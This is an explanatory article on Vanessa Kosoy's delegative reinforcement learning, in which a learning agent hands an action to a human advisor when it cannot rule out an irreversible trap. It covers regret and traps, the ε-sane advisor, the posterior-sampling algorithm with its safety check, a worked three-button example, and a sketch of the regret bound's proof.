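# Delegative reinforcement learning: agents that plan for themselves and ask a human when an action might be irreversible

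## What problem is delegative reinforcement learning meant to solve?

Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) is a mathematical setting in which a learning system acts in an unknown world and may, at any step, let an advisor, usually a human, decide instead. It is meant to address the problem that a system learning by trial and error has to make errors, and in some worlds a single error can't be undone. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has developed DRL since 2017. It belongs to learning theory, the mathematical study of which tasks an algorithm can learn and how much experience it needs to learn them.

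### Reward, policy and regret

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. In each round, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes that state and receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a complete rule for picking actions, given everything that has happened so far. The agent does not initially know how the world responds to its actions, so it has to look for a good policy while already facing the consequences of the one it follows.

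DRL, like much of reinforcement learning theory, models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

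The rounds go on forever, so the rewards need some weighting before anyone can add them up. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1: a reward that arrives n rounds from now counts γⁿ times as much as one that arrives at once. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 rounds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) = 100 rounds ahead. With γ = 0.999 it looks about 1,000 rounds ahead. This length is the horizon. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the discounted sum by 1−γ, which keeps the total utility between 0 and 1:

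U = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

An agent that earns the full reward of 1 on every round then has utility 1, whatever the horizon.

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the world in advance. It is the expected utility of the best policy for the true world, minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. Somebody with full knowledge could follow the best policy from the first round, but a learner usually has to spend some rounds finding out how things work, so it usually has some regret. Theorists therefore count an agent as having learned its world if the total reward it loses grows more slowly than the horizon ("sublinear regret"), so that the average loss per round becomes negligible when the agent plans far enough ahead. On the normalised scale, this means regret falls towards 0 as γ approaches 1.

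This is achievable in simple cases. For example, an agent might face two slot machines without knowing which one pays out more often. Each pull of the worse machine costs it a fraction of a coin. The agent can try both until it is nearly sure which is better, then stay with that one, and the number of pulls it wastes grows far more slowly than the number it makes. Problems like this, in which the world has no states to move between, are called multi-armed bandits, and learning theorists have long had algorithms with sublinear regret for them. These algorithms rely on the fact that a wrong pull wastes only that pull and does not affect later ones.

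### Traps, and two worlds that no learner can handle

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to the horizon. However well the agent behaves afterwards, it keeps losing a fixed share of the reward it could have had.

Her example has two states. The agent starts in s₁, where it stays and receives a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to s₂, a trap where it remains and receives a reward of 0 each round, whatever it does. In a mirror world, the two actions are swapped, so *b* keeps the agent in s₁ with a reward of 1 each round and *a* leads to s₂.

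An agent that does not know which of the two worlds it is in has no information to guide its first move. Suppose it starts with *b* with probability p. In the first world, it then falls into the trap with probability p and keeps only the first round's reward, so its regret is at least pγ. In the mirror world, *a* leads to the trap, and the agent starts with *a* with probability 1−p, so its regret is at least (1−p)γ. These two bounds add up to γ, so the regret is at least γ/2 in at least one of the worlds. For γ = 0.99 that is 0.495, about half of the available reward. A longer horizon only raises this lower bound towards one half.

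The argument holds however clever the agent is and however much computing power it has. After its first move the agent knows which world it is in, but in one of the two worlds it is then too late. Adding a third action, "wait", would not help unless waiting revealed what the other two do. Irreversibility is what makes the problem impossible rather than an ordinary learning problem. If *b* instead gave no reward for one round and left the agent where it was, the agent could try *b* once and lose only a single reward, which is a hundredth of the total at a horizon of 100 and a thousandth at 1,000.

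The paper defines this in terms of actions. V⁰(s) is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the best utility still attainable from state s, and Q⁰(s, *a*) is the same limit after taking action *a* in s. An action is safe if Q⁰(s, *a*) equals V⁰(s). If Q⁰(s, *a*) is lower, the action has destroyed long-run value and the agent has entered a trap. This differs from the everyday meaning of "trap". A detour that gives no reward for fifty rounds and then leads back is not a trap, because fifty rounds are a vanishing share of a long enough future. A move that leaves the agent with 0.9 per round forever, when it could have had 1, does enter a trap, although nobody would call it a catastrophe. A loss that no policy could have avoided is not a trap, because even the best policy incurs it.

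### The two usual ways out

Most performance guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that exclude the example. One way to exclude it is to assume that the world contains no traps. A common form of this assumption is ergodicity, which means that from every state, some policy leads to every other state with certainty. The two-world example violates it, since nothing leads from s₂ back to s₁. An agent in an ergodic world can try everything and still get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that this simplification is unlike the ones engineers are used to. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise has another shape, but one that disregards irreversible mistakes may fail completely in a world where they are possible.

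The other way to avoid the problem is to divide time into episodes. In the simplest version, the world returns to its starting state after each episode, as in a video game, so a fatal mistake ruins only the rest of that episode. A subtler version doesn't reset the world but changes how the agent is scored. In each episode, the agent is compared with a policy that behaves as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one, so damage from earlier episodes doesn't count against the agent.

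To apply the second version to the two-world example, suppose each episode lasts 100 rounds and the agent takes *b* on its first round in the world where *b* is fatal. It loses 99 rewards in the first episode. In every later episode, the comparison policy also starts from s₂, where nobody can earn anything, so the agent's regret is 0. Over ten thousand episodes the agent collects one reward out of a possible million, but its average regret per episode is below 0.01, so it meets the definition of having learned its world.

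Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees, if they cover a sufficiently general class of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter. They have a phase of random exploration, and an agent that keeps taking random actions beside a cliff will eventually walk off it. One example is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action in a small fraction of rounds. It is common in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

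Kosoy's examples of tasks where learning through fatal mistakes is intolerable are operating a spacecraft, which is expensive and breakable, and surgery or rescue work, where lives depend on the outcome. A spacecraft that has burned its fuel in the wrong direction can't return or be launched again, so neither ergodicity nor resetting holds. Surgery can be treated as an episodic problem, since each new patient is something like a fresh start, but the guarantee would still allow a long series of fatal mistakes during training. A good enough simulator would remove the difficulty in both cases, but Kosoy is concerned with tasks for which no simulator captures all the intricacies of the physical world.

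### Too cautious or too bold

A Bayesian agent weighs risks by assigning a probability to each hypothesis about the world, updating these probabilities as it observes, and picking the policy with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) describes such an agent as caught between two dangers, "Bayesian paranoia" and traps.

A small calculation shows both. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per round, while an untried action leads permanently to a state that gives either 1 or 0 per round. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the bad outcome, the untried action has an expected reward of 0.4 per round, so the agent stays with the familiar one. Staying teaches it nothing about the untried action, so its belief doesn't change and it never tries that action. If the untried action was in fact the good one, the agent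 forever misses half of the reward it could have had. If the agent instead starts with a probability of 0.4, it tries the new action immediately, and if the outcome is bad, it gets no reward from then on. In both cases, the choice depends only on the agent's initial belief, not on anything it observes along the way.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a popular way to make the cautious agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If it gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.6, it draws the favourable hypothesis four times in ten. Its belief does not change until it tries the new action, so the chance that it still hasn't tried it after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This persistence is why the method works in a world without traps, but it also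 means that the agent will almost certainly fall into the trap if there is one.

The pattern holds well beyond such toy cases. Marcus Hutter had defined AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable world, and had conjectured that its average performance would approach the best possible in all of them, but this turned out to be false. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), call this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents have a principled way to decide when to explore. They added a separate exploration component to an agent similar to AIXI, and the resulting agent's average performance does approach the best possible, at least in deterministic worlds and for some forms of discounting.

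Cohen and colleagues studied where that kind of exploration leads for asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected future reward from its current position converges to the best attainable from there, either outright or on average over time. Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world gives near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, for any given event, an agent that is asymptotically optimal outright will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because for an advanced agent in the real world it would mean a great loss of ability. According to the paper, the result also holds for all existing asymptotically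 optimal agents, including one based on posterior sampling, even where the assumption about near-maximal reward fails.

Asymptotic optimality is an odd standard because an agent can meet it only by risking its own destruction. It measures performance from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no policy would do better from there. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason. Regret measured from the first round includes the loss from entering the trap, and by that measure the agent in the two-world example cannot succeed. Changing the measure only affects whether the failure appears in the score.

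The theorem of Cohen and colleagues describes what happens eventually, without specifying when, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. It does not cover agents that already know something about their world, and Kosoy looks for the solution among such agents.

### Borrowing what a person already knows

If no algorithm can tell the two worlds apart in time, the agent needs information from somewhere other than its own trials. Kosoy argues that requiring prior knowledge is a weaker demand than it sounds, since people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can accomplish. The problem is getting that knowledge into the machine. Somebody could write it out as a formal specification, but it is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. The alternative is to keep a human involved while the agent learns, so that the agent can gain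 the knowledge from the human's decisions.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same case from the designer's side. The designer's knowledge of the world limits the utility they can guarantee, whatever learning method they use. But they can reasonably expect the agent to do as well as that knowledge allows, and should not have to settle for one that is optimal only relative to a simple, general-purpose prior. I think this goal is more modest than it first appears, because the agent will share its designer's ignorance, but it is still much more than an agent learning alone can offer.

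In the two-world example, the agent can delegate its first move to someone who knows which action is fatal. That person takes *a* in the first world and *b* in the mirror world. By watching, the agent learns which world it is in, and it can then act alone forever with no regret.

Asking the advisor on every round would not solve the problem in general, though. In a bandit problem, no action can do lasting harm, so even an advisor who picks machines at random is safe to follow. But an agent that always defers to this advisor does no better than chance and loses a constant share of the reward however long it plays. The agent needs the advisor for safety and its own learning for performance, and the remaining problem is when to rely on each.

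Jeffery Clouse studied agents that ask for help before Kosoy did. Clouse's dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), set out to combine learning from a teacher with learning from reward. For the setting, which Clouse called "ask for help", Kosoy cites a 1997 technical report with the same title. When she took it up twenty years later, she found few theoretical results about it. Her first version, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hid both the reward and the workings of the world from the agent and required a strong assumption about the advisor. In October of the same year, Kosoy (2017) introduced the version called DRL in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which let the agent see the reward and assumed less about the advisor. She wrote further posts that November,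 on catastrophes and on corrupted signals, and in July 2018 she included DRL in a broader research agenda on AI alignment. The 2019 paper went to a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, one of the main conferences in the field. To her knowledge, no earlier author had proved a regret bound for a setting in which prior knowledge or human intervention keeps the agent out of traps. In *New paper* (2019), which announced the work, MIRI conceded that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

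On each round, a DRL agent either takes an ordinary action or a special action, written ⊥, that delegates the round to the advisor. The advisor then chooses from the same set of ordinary actions, with the same effect as if the agent had chosen, and the agent observes both the choice and the resulting state. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* points out that the two must therefore share one set of controls and take turns. A person at a keyboard and a program that sends the same keystrokes meet this requirement, but a cook and a robot working side by side in a kitchen do not. The agent acts alone when it is confident enough that an action is safe, and delegates otherwise. Kosoy proves that, over a long enough horizon, such an agent can bring its regret arbitrarily close to zero, counted from the first round and without any resets, while delegating on a smaller and smaller share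 of the rounds. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

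## How does the agent decide when to act and when to ask?

The agent learns which actions are fatal by watching an advisor who avoids them, so it matters exactly what the advisor avoids. Kosoy states the assumption about the advisor in terms of two sets of actions for each state s. A⁰(s) contains the safe actions, which leave the best attainable long-run value unchanged. A*(s) contains the Blackwell optimal actions, which are best for any agent with a long enough horizon.

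The condition "long enough" is needed because the best action can change with the horizon. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.5 per round, or move to a place that gives 1 per round but takes ten unrewarded rounds to reach. Staying is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth γ¹⁰, so leaving is better once γ exceeds about 0.933, a horizon of about 15 rounds. Every finite MDP has a threshold beyond which the best actions no longer change, and A*(s) contains the actions that are best in state s beyond that threshold.

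An advisor's policy υ assigns a probability υ(a | s) to each action a in each state s. For a number ε between 0 and 1, Kosoy calls the policy ε-sane for a given MDP if two conditions hold in every state s:

1. υ(a | s) > 0 only for actions a in A⁰(s).
2. υ(a | s) > ε for at least one action a in A*(s).

The first condition allows no exceptions, so an advisor who enters a trap even once in a million rounds fails it. The second is lax, and with ε = 0.01 the advisor can waste 98 rounds out of 100 as long as this does no lasting harm.

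Sanity in this sense depends on the world as well as the person. Someone who presses the left button four times in five and the right button otherwise is ε-sane (for ε below 0.2) on a machine where the right button does useful work and the left one does nothing. On a machine where the left button starts a fire, the same person fails the first condition. An agent that sees these presses and assumes the person is sane can therefore infer that the left button doesn't start a fire.

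### What the agent knows at the start

The agent begins with N hypotheses and gives each the same initial probability, 1/N. Each hypothesis is a pair (Tᵏ, υᵏ), where Tᵏ gives the transition probabilities of a possible world and υᵏ is the policy of a possible advisor. The hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward function, so the agent knows which states give high reward, but not which actions lead to them or how the advisor behaves.

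In each pair, υᵏ must be ε-sane for the world that Tᵏ describes. So the list can include a world where the red button is fatal only if that world is paired with an advisor who never presses it there. If the agent then sees the advisor press the red button, it can rule that world out without any explanation from the advisor.

Before the first round, the agent computes a policy π*ᵏ for each hypothesis k. In every state, this policy picks an action that would be long-run optimal if k were true and that υᵏ takes with probability above ε. The second condition of ε-sanity guarantees that such an action exists.

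### The procedure

The agent divides time into intervals of T rounds. The algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check added:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current beliefs as the probabilities.
2. On each round, it looks up the action a that the best policy for the drawn hypothesis prescribes in the current state s.
3. It checks a against every hypothesis k that still has positive probability. If υᵏ(a | s) is above zero for all of them, it takes a. If υᵏ(a | s) is zero for even one of them, it delegates.
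4. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action, and updates its beliefs.
5. It sets the probability of any hypothesis below the threshold η to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

The check in step 3 uses only the agent's own models. Kosoy points out that when the algorithm looks up υᵏ, it is examining a hypothesis about what the advisor may do, not delegating. The advisor acts only when the agent plays ⊥.

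If the true hypothesis is still on the list and an action passes the check, the real advisor has a nonzero chance of taking that action in this state. However small that chance is, the action is safe, because the real advisor takes only safe actions. The agent can draw this conclusion without knowing which hypothesis is true. The check is stricter than safety requires. An action that is harmless under every hypothesis still leads to delegation if, under one of them, the advisor never takes it.

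When the agent delegates, the advisor acts as they usually would in that state, without knowing what the agent was about to do. The agent then continues with the same policy from the resulting state. The reward depends only on the state, so delegating reduces it only if the advisor picks a worse action than the agent would have picked.

The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule. If the agent took action a itself and the world moved from s to t, the agent multiplies its belief in hypothesis k by the probability that k gave to this move. If it delegated and the advisor took action c, there is a second factor, the probability that k gave to the advisor's choice:

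- after acting: belief(k) × Tᵏ(t | s, a)
- after delegating: belief(k) × υᵏ(c | s) × Tᵏ(t | s, c)

The agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. Every round is therefore evidence about the world half of the hypothesis, but only delegated rounds are also evidence about the advisor half.

The agent keeps the drawn hypothesis for T rounds because many plans yield reward only after several steps. If it drew a new hypothesis every round, it could keep switching plans before any of them had time to work. But a long interval makes it slow to drop a wrong hypothesis that the evidence has not yet refuted.

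A hypothesis can also lose all its probability partway through the interval for which the agent drew it, which leaves the agent without a plan. Kosoy's algorithm does not draw a replacement until the interval ends. In the meantime, the agent takes any action that passes the check under all surviving hypotheses, and delegates if there is none. If several actions pass, the published pseudocode picks the last one in the list without comparing them. Waiting for the interval to end can waste up to T−1 rounds each time. An engineer would probably have the agent draw again at once, but fixed intervals are easier to analyse.

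Something may also happen that every surviving hypothesis rules out. The rescaling would then require dividing by zero. Kosoy doesn't specify what the agent should do in this case, but suggests that it could, for example, return to its initial beliefs. In her setting, the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, so this can only happen after the agent has discarded it.

Once the agent has the N best policies, each round takes little computation. The agent needs at most one lookup per action and hypothesis, followed by N multiplications. The difficulty is that N is enormous for any realistic description of the world.

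### A machine with three buttons

To see how the parts work together, suppose a machine has three buttons, *a*, *b* and *c*. One makes it work, one makes it idle and one breaks it for good, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The state shows what kind of button was last pressed. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each round in the working state and 0 for each round in the idle or broken state. The machine starts idle.

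While the machine is intact, the advisor presses the working button with probability 0.2 and the idle button with probability 0.8, and never presses the button that breaks it. Idling is safe because the machine can go back to work on the next round. The working button is the only long-run optimal choice, so this advisor is ε-sane for any ε below 0.2. Once the machine is broken, every button is equally good and both conditions hold trivially. Acting alone, the advisor earns an average of 0.2 per round.

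The three roles can be assigned to the three buttons in six ways, which gives six hypotheses. Suppose the first is true. The table shows the agent's beliefs at the start, after it sees the advisor idle by pressing *b*, and after it then sees the advisor work by pressing *a*.

| Hypothesis | *a* | *b* | *c* | At the start | After *b* idles | After *a* works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | work | idle | trap | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
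| 2 | work | trap | idle | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | idle | work | trap | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | trap | work | idle | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | idle | trap | work | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | trap | idle | work | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent first draws hypothesis 4, whose best policy is to press *b*. Under hypotheses 2 and 5, *b* is the trap and the advisor never presses it, so the check fails and the agent delegates. Any other first draw would also lead it to delegate, because each button is the trap in two of the six hypotheses.

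The advisor presses *b* and the machine idles. Under hypotheses 2 and 5, the advisor would never have pressed *b*. Hypotheses 3 and 4 allowed it, but the machine would then have started working. Only hypotheses 1 and 6 remain, and they are equally likely because both gave the observation a probability of 0.8.

Partway through the interval, the agent has now ruled out hypothesis 4, the one it had drawn. Under both remaining hypotheses, the advisor might press *b*, but *a* is the trap under one and *c* under the other. The agent therefore presses *b* itself until the interval ends. If T is 10, it idles for nine rounds and learns nothing.

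At the start of the next interval, the agent draws hypothesis 1 or hypothesis 6. It would press *a* under hypothesis 1 and *c* under hypothesis 6, but each is the trap under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates on every round whichever it draws. While the advisor idles, the agent's belief in each hypothesis stays at one half, because idling is equally likely under both. When the advisor presses *a* and the machine works, the probability of hypothesis 6 falls to zero.

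Once the agent has ruled out the idle button, one remaining button works and the other breaks the machine, and the agent can tell them apart only by seeing which one the advisor chooses. Each delegation has a 0.2 probability of identifying the working button, so the agent needs an average of 1/0.2 = 5 delegations to identify it. The chance that 20 delegations are not enough is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

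From the next interval on, the agent presses *a* every round without asking. With T = 10 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, it loses fewer than 22 rewards on average compared with someone who knew the working button from the start. It loses four of these when it delegates and the advisor idles. It can also lose its drawn hypothesis up to twice, idling for up to nine more rounds each time. Its average reward is above 0.997 per round and approaches 1 as the horizon grows. An agent that followed the advisor for all 10,000 rounds would lose about 8,000 rewards.

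If the advisor presses *a* on the first delegation, hypotheses 1 and 2 both remain possible, each with probability one half. The agent then presses *a* forever and never learns which of the other two buttons is the trap. It doesn't need to, because *a* is the best action and passes the check under both hypotheses. The agent delegates only when it is uncertain whether its next action is safe.

The same is true of uncertainty about the advisor. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the advisor works in 20 or 50 per cent of rounds. Pairing the six machines with the two advisors gives twelve hypotheses. After the advisor idles through four delegated rounds, the agent's belief that it has the lazier advisor has risen from 0.5 to about 0.87. This doesn't affect the check, because either advisor might press the working button.

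Without the check, the agent would be an ordinary posterior sampler, which draws a hypothesis and presses the button that works under it. Its first press is equally likely to be the working button or the trap, so it would break the machine half the time. In this example, delegation removes that risk and takes about five requests.

### Beliefs that never reach zero

In the three-button example, each informative observation refutes some hypotheses outright, so the threshold η has no effect as long as it is below 1/6. In general it must be below 1/N, or the agent could discard its entire list of hypotheses at the start. Most real evidence makes a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could block an action until the advisor happened to take it.

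Kosoy explains that discarding unlikely hypotheses allows the agent to "take calculated risks". For example, suppose hypotheses 1 and 6 remain, each with probability one half, and the machine has a warning lamp. If *a* is the working button (hypothesis 1), the lamp stays dark in 90 per cent of rounds. If *a* is the trap (hypothesis 6), it stays dark in only 30 per cent. Three dark rounds make hypothesis 1 27 times as likely as hypothesis 6, so the probability of hypothesis 6 falls to 1/28, or about 0.036. With η = 0.05, the agent discards hypothesis 6 and presses *a* without asking, which breaks the machine in one such case out of 28. With η = 0.01, it would wait for five dark rounds, which bring the probability down to 1/244.

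Discarding unlikely hypotheses can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose it knows that one button is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and it has two equally likely hypotheses about a second button. Either the second button gives a reward of 1 per round and the advisor presses it in one round out of five, or it is a trap and the advisor never presses it. Whenever the agent draws the first hypothesis, it delegates, and each time the advisor then presses the safe button, the odds of that hypothesis are multiplied by 0.8. After 14 such rounds, its probability is about 0.042. This is below η = 0.05, so the agent discards the hypothesis and keeps pressing the safe button. But if the second button is good, there is still about a 4.4 per cent chance that the advisor doesn't press it in 14 rounds, in which case the agent permanently gives up half of the attainable reward.

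Discarding is final in both cases, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A lower η makes both mistakes rarer but increases the number of delegations. With a longer horizon, an irreversible mistake loses more reward, while a delegated round loses as little as before. Kosoy therefore lowers η as the horizon grows, so an agent that plans further ahead needs more evidence before it acts alone.

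### Actions the agent has never seen the advisor take

The agent restricts itself to actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the current state, even if it has not seen the human take them. This rule comes from Vanessa Kosoy's correction to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which first described the agent as "restricting itself to actions that it has seen the human do" and now includes the correction.

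The difference matters even in the machine example. The machine is idle when the advisor first presses *a*. On the next round it is working, and the agent has never observed the advisor in that state. Under the stricter rule, the agent would have to delegate again until the advisor pressed *a* there too, which takes another five delegations on average. Kosoy's agent doesn't have to, because in each of its hypotheses the buttons have the same roles and the advisor has the same habits in both states.

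Kosoy's agent saves more delegations when there are more states. If a thousand rooms each had a machine wired the same way, an agent that copies only what it has seen would need about five delegations per room, or 5,000 in total. Kosoy's agent would need about five altogether, provided the machines are wired identically under all its hypotheses. The difficulty of learning therefore depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

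The agent can delegate less often only because of what it assumes about the rooms. If the wiring could differ from room to room in any combination, there would be 6¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, and observations in one room would give the agent no information about the next. It would then have to delegate in every room. Wrongly assuming that the rooms are alike is more dangerous. If one room has different wiring and no hypothesis allows for that, *a* passes the check there as well, and the agent may break the machine without asking.

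### Planning, imitating and always asking

Kosoy's agent uses the advisor only to learn which actions are safe. It chooses among the safe actions itself by model-based consequentialist reasoning, which means it uses a model of the world to predict which states each action leads to and compares the rewards.

An imitator, by contrast, only learns to do what the advisor does. On the three-button machine, a perfect imitator works in 20 per cent of rounds and earns 0.2 per round. An imitator that always picks the advisor's most frequent action idles forever and earns nothing. Observing the same advisor for longer would not increase either imitator's reward. Kosoy's agent treats the advisor's idling as evidence that idling is safe, and it needs to press the working button only once to learn how to earn the full reward.

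The gap becomes much wider when success takes several steps. Suppose the machine starts giving rewards only after ten consecutive presses of the working button, and one press of the idle button resets it. Idling still does no lasting damage, so the advisor remains sane. But the chance that the advisor presses the working button in all of any given ten rounds is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. A perfect imitator would wait about 12 million rounds on average for its first reward. Kosoy's agent needs about five delegations to identify the working button. After that, it can press the button ten times in a row and then collect 1 per round.

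The agent can reach a result that the advisor has probably never reached, because it can reliably combine steps that the advisor takes only occasionally. Each step must still be one that the advisor might take in that state, so the agent can't follow even a good plan if the advisor would never take its first step.

The advisor's skill affects how long the agent takes to learn, but not its eventual average reward. If the advisor pressed the working button in only one round out of a hundred, the agent would need about 100 delegations instead of five, and its average reward would still approach 1. An agent that imitated this advisor would average 0.01 per round.

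Always delegating is also safe, and on the three-button machine it earns exactly what the advisor earns. How far that falls below the best possible reward depends on the advisor. In the bandit problem with ten slot machines, a random advisor chooses the best one with probability 0.1 and is therefore ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If the best machine pays 0.9 on average and the other nine pay 0.5, the advisor averages 0.54, so an agent that always delegates has a regret of 0.36 at every horizon. Its regret is zero only when all the machines pay equally.

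If the advisor picks at random under every hypothesis, every machine passes the check on every round, so Kosoy's agent never delegates. The algorithm then reduces to ordinary posterior sampling, which finds the best machine by trying them. Because constant delegation fails even in this case, Kosoy notes that her regret bound would be meaningful even without a limit on the number of delegations.

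## What does the theory guarantee, and why does the proof work?

On the three-button machine, anyone can check by hand that the agent does well. Corollary 1 in Kosoy's 2019 paper limits the agent's regret for any finite list of hypotheses that contains the true one and pairs every world with an advisor who is ε-sane for it. Whichever hypothesis on the list is true,

regret < C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4)

C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified and that is the same for every problem. Ξ (the Greek letter xi) collects everything about the problem except the horizon:

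Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4)

N is the number of hypotheses, ln N is its natural logarithm, and |A| is the number of ordinary actions. ε is the probability from the definition of a sane advisor, so an advisor with a smaller ε may take the best action less often. The term t̄ measures how much the agent loses from a mistake it can recover from.

The regret here is on the normalised scale, where 1 means losing everything. Learning theorists usually quote the total loss over n rounds, where n is the horizon 1/(1−γ). The average loss per round shrinks like n^(−1/4), so the total grows like n^(3/4), which is sublinear regret, counted from the first round and without resets. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on the total loss becomes only eight times larger, and the limit on the average loss halves.

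Corollary 1 also limits how often the agent asks. For any number K, the probability that it delegates more than K times is at most

C · (Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4) + D/K), where D = (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1−γ))^(1/4)

The number of delegations scales with D, which grows like n^(1/4), so a horizon 16 times longer only doubles D. The count covers the agent's entire infinite run, not just the rounds within its horizon.

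Both results require a long enough horizon. It must exceed the threshold beyond which the Blackwell optimal actions are the best ones in every hypothesis. Also, 1−γ must be at most (t̄+1)³ · min(ε, 1/|A|) / (N² ln N), so that the interval length Kosoy chooses is at least about one round.

### What a recoverable mistake costs

For each world, V(s, γ) is the best utility attainable from state s at discount factor γ. Kosoy defines t for that world as the fastest rate at which V changes with γ, over all states and all discount factors between the agent's own and 1. The term t̄ is the average of t over the N hypotheses.

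For example, if a place gives a reward of 1 per round and the agent is ten rounds away from it, the best attainable utility is γ¹⁰. Its derivative with respect to γ is 10γ⁹, which is nearly 10 when γ is close to 1. Being ten rounds away also loses the agent ten rewards, or about 10(1−γ) on the normalised scale. So t is roughly the number of rewards the agent can lose through one recoverable mistake.

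Traps don't add to t because V is 0 on the broken machine for every γ, which makes its rate of change 0 too. So the proof has to deal with traps separately.

### From the average to the worst case

Corollary 1 follows from Theorem 1, which leaves the discard threshold η and the interval length T open:

average regret ≤ C · [ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ) · T · ln N / η) + (1−γ) · T · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / η²]

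Kosoy calculates the agent's regret in the case where each of the N hypotheses is true, then averages the N results. This average is the agent's expected regret when each hypothesis is equally likely to be true, as the agent initially believes.

Multiplying this bound on average regret by N gives a bound for each hypothesis, because regret is never negative. For example, if ten regrets average 0.01, none can exceed 0.1. This step is crude and accounts for N⁴ of the N⁶ in Ξ.

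Kosoy derives each term in the brackets separately. In order, the terms account for the losses from discarding the true hypothesis, ending an interval in a poor position, following a wrong hypothesis, and delegating.

### A signal that exists only in the proof

Discarding hypotheses creates a difficulty for Kosoy's proof, which requires the agent's beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly and every surviving hypothesis to have a probability of at least η. An agent that sets a small probability to zero without having refuted the hypothesis breaks Bayes' rule.

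She gets around this by first analysing the agent in an imaginary setting where it receives one extra signal. The signal reveals the true hypothesis if that hypothesis's probability falls below η, and is blank otherwise. If the probability of some hypothesis falls below η and the signal is still blank, that hypothesis must be false, so the agent is now correct to set its probability to zero. The agent also can't discard the true hypothesis, because the signal reveals it when its probability falls below η.

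In this setting the agent never enters a trap, because the true hypothesis always takes part in the safety check.

The real agent receives no such signal, but this matters only if it discards the true hypothesis. As long as its beliefs follow Bayes' rule, a hypothesis it gives a probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time. The agent can discard at most N−1 of its N hypotheses, so the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most η(N−1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this is below 1 per cent. Even if discarding the true hypothesis always led to disaster, the resulting average regret would be of order ηN.

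All the irreversible damage that the theorem allows for is in this one term. The remaining terms cover mistakes from which the agent recovers.

### Measuring regret one interval at a time

Because the agent in the imaginary setting does no lasting damage, Kosoy can add up its regret interval by interval. For each interval, she compares the agent with a policy that behaves as the agent did until the interval begins and optimally from then on. Episodic guarantees use the same kind of comparison, which doesn't count damage done before the interval. The comparison is fair here because the agent has done no lasting damage.

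An agent can fall behind this policy by collecting less reward during the interval or by finishing it in a worse state. Kosoy bounds the loss from a worse final state using the fact that the agent and the comparison policy both take only safe actions, so both have the same expected long-run value when the interval ends. They can still differ in the short term. For instance, one may have reached the place where it receives reward while the other is still ten rounds away. Such differences add a loss of order t(1−γ).

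About 1/((1−γ)T) intervals fit into one horizon. Multiplying this number by the loss per interval gives a total loss of order t/T, which averages to the term t̄/T in the theorem. If a recoverable mistake loses nine rewards and an interval lasts 1,000 rounds, the total loss is on the order of nine rewards per thousand rounds.

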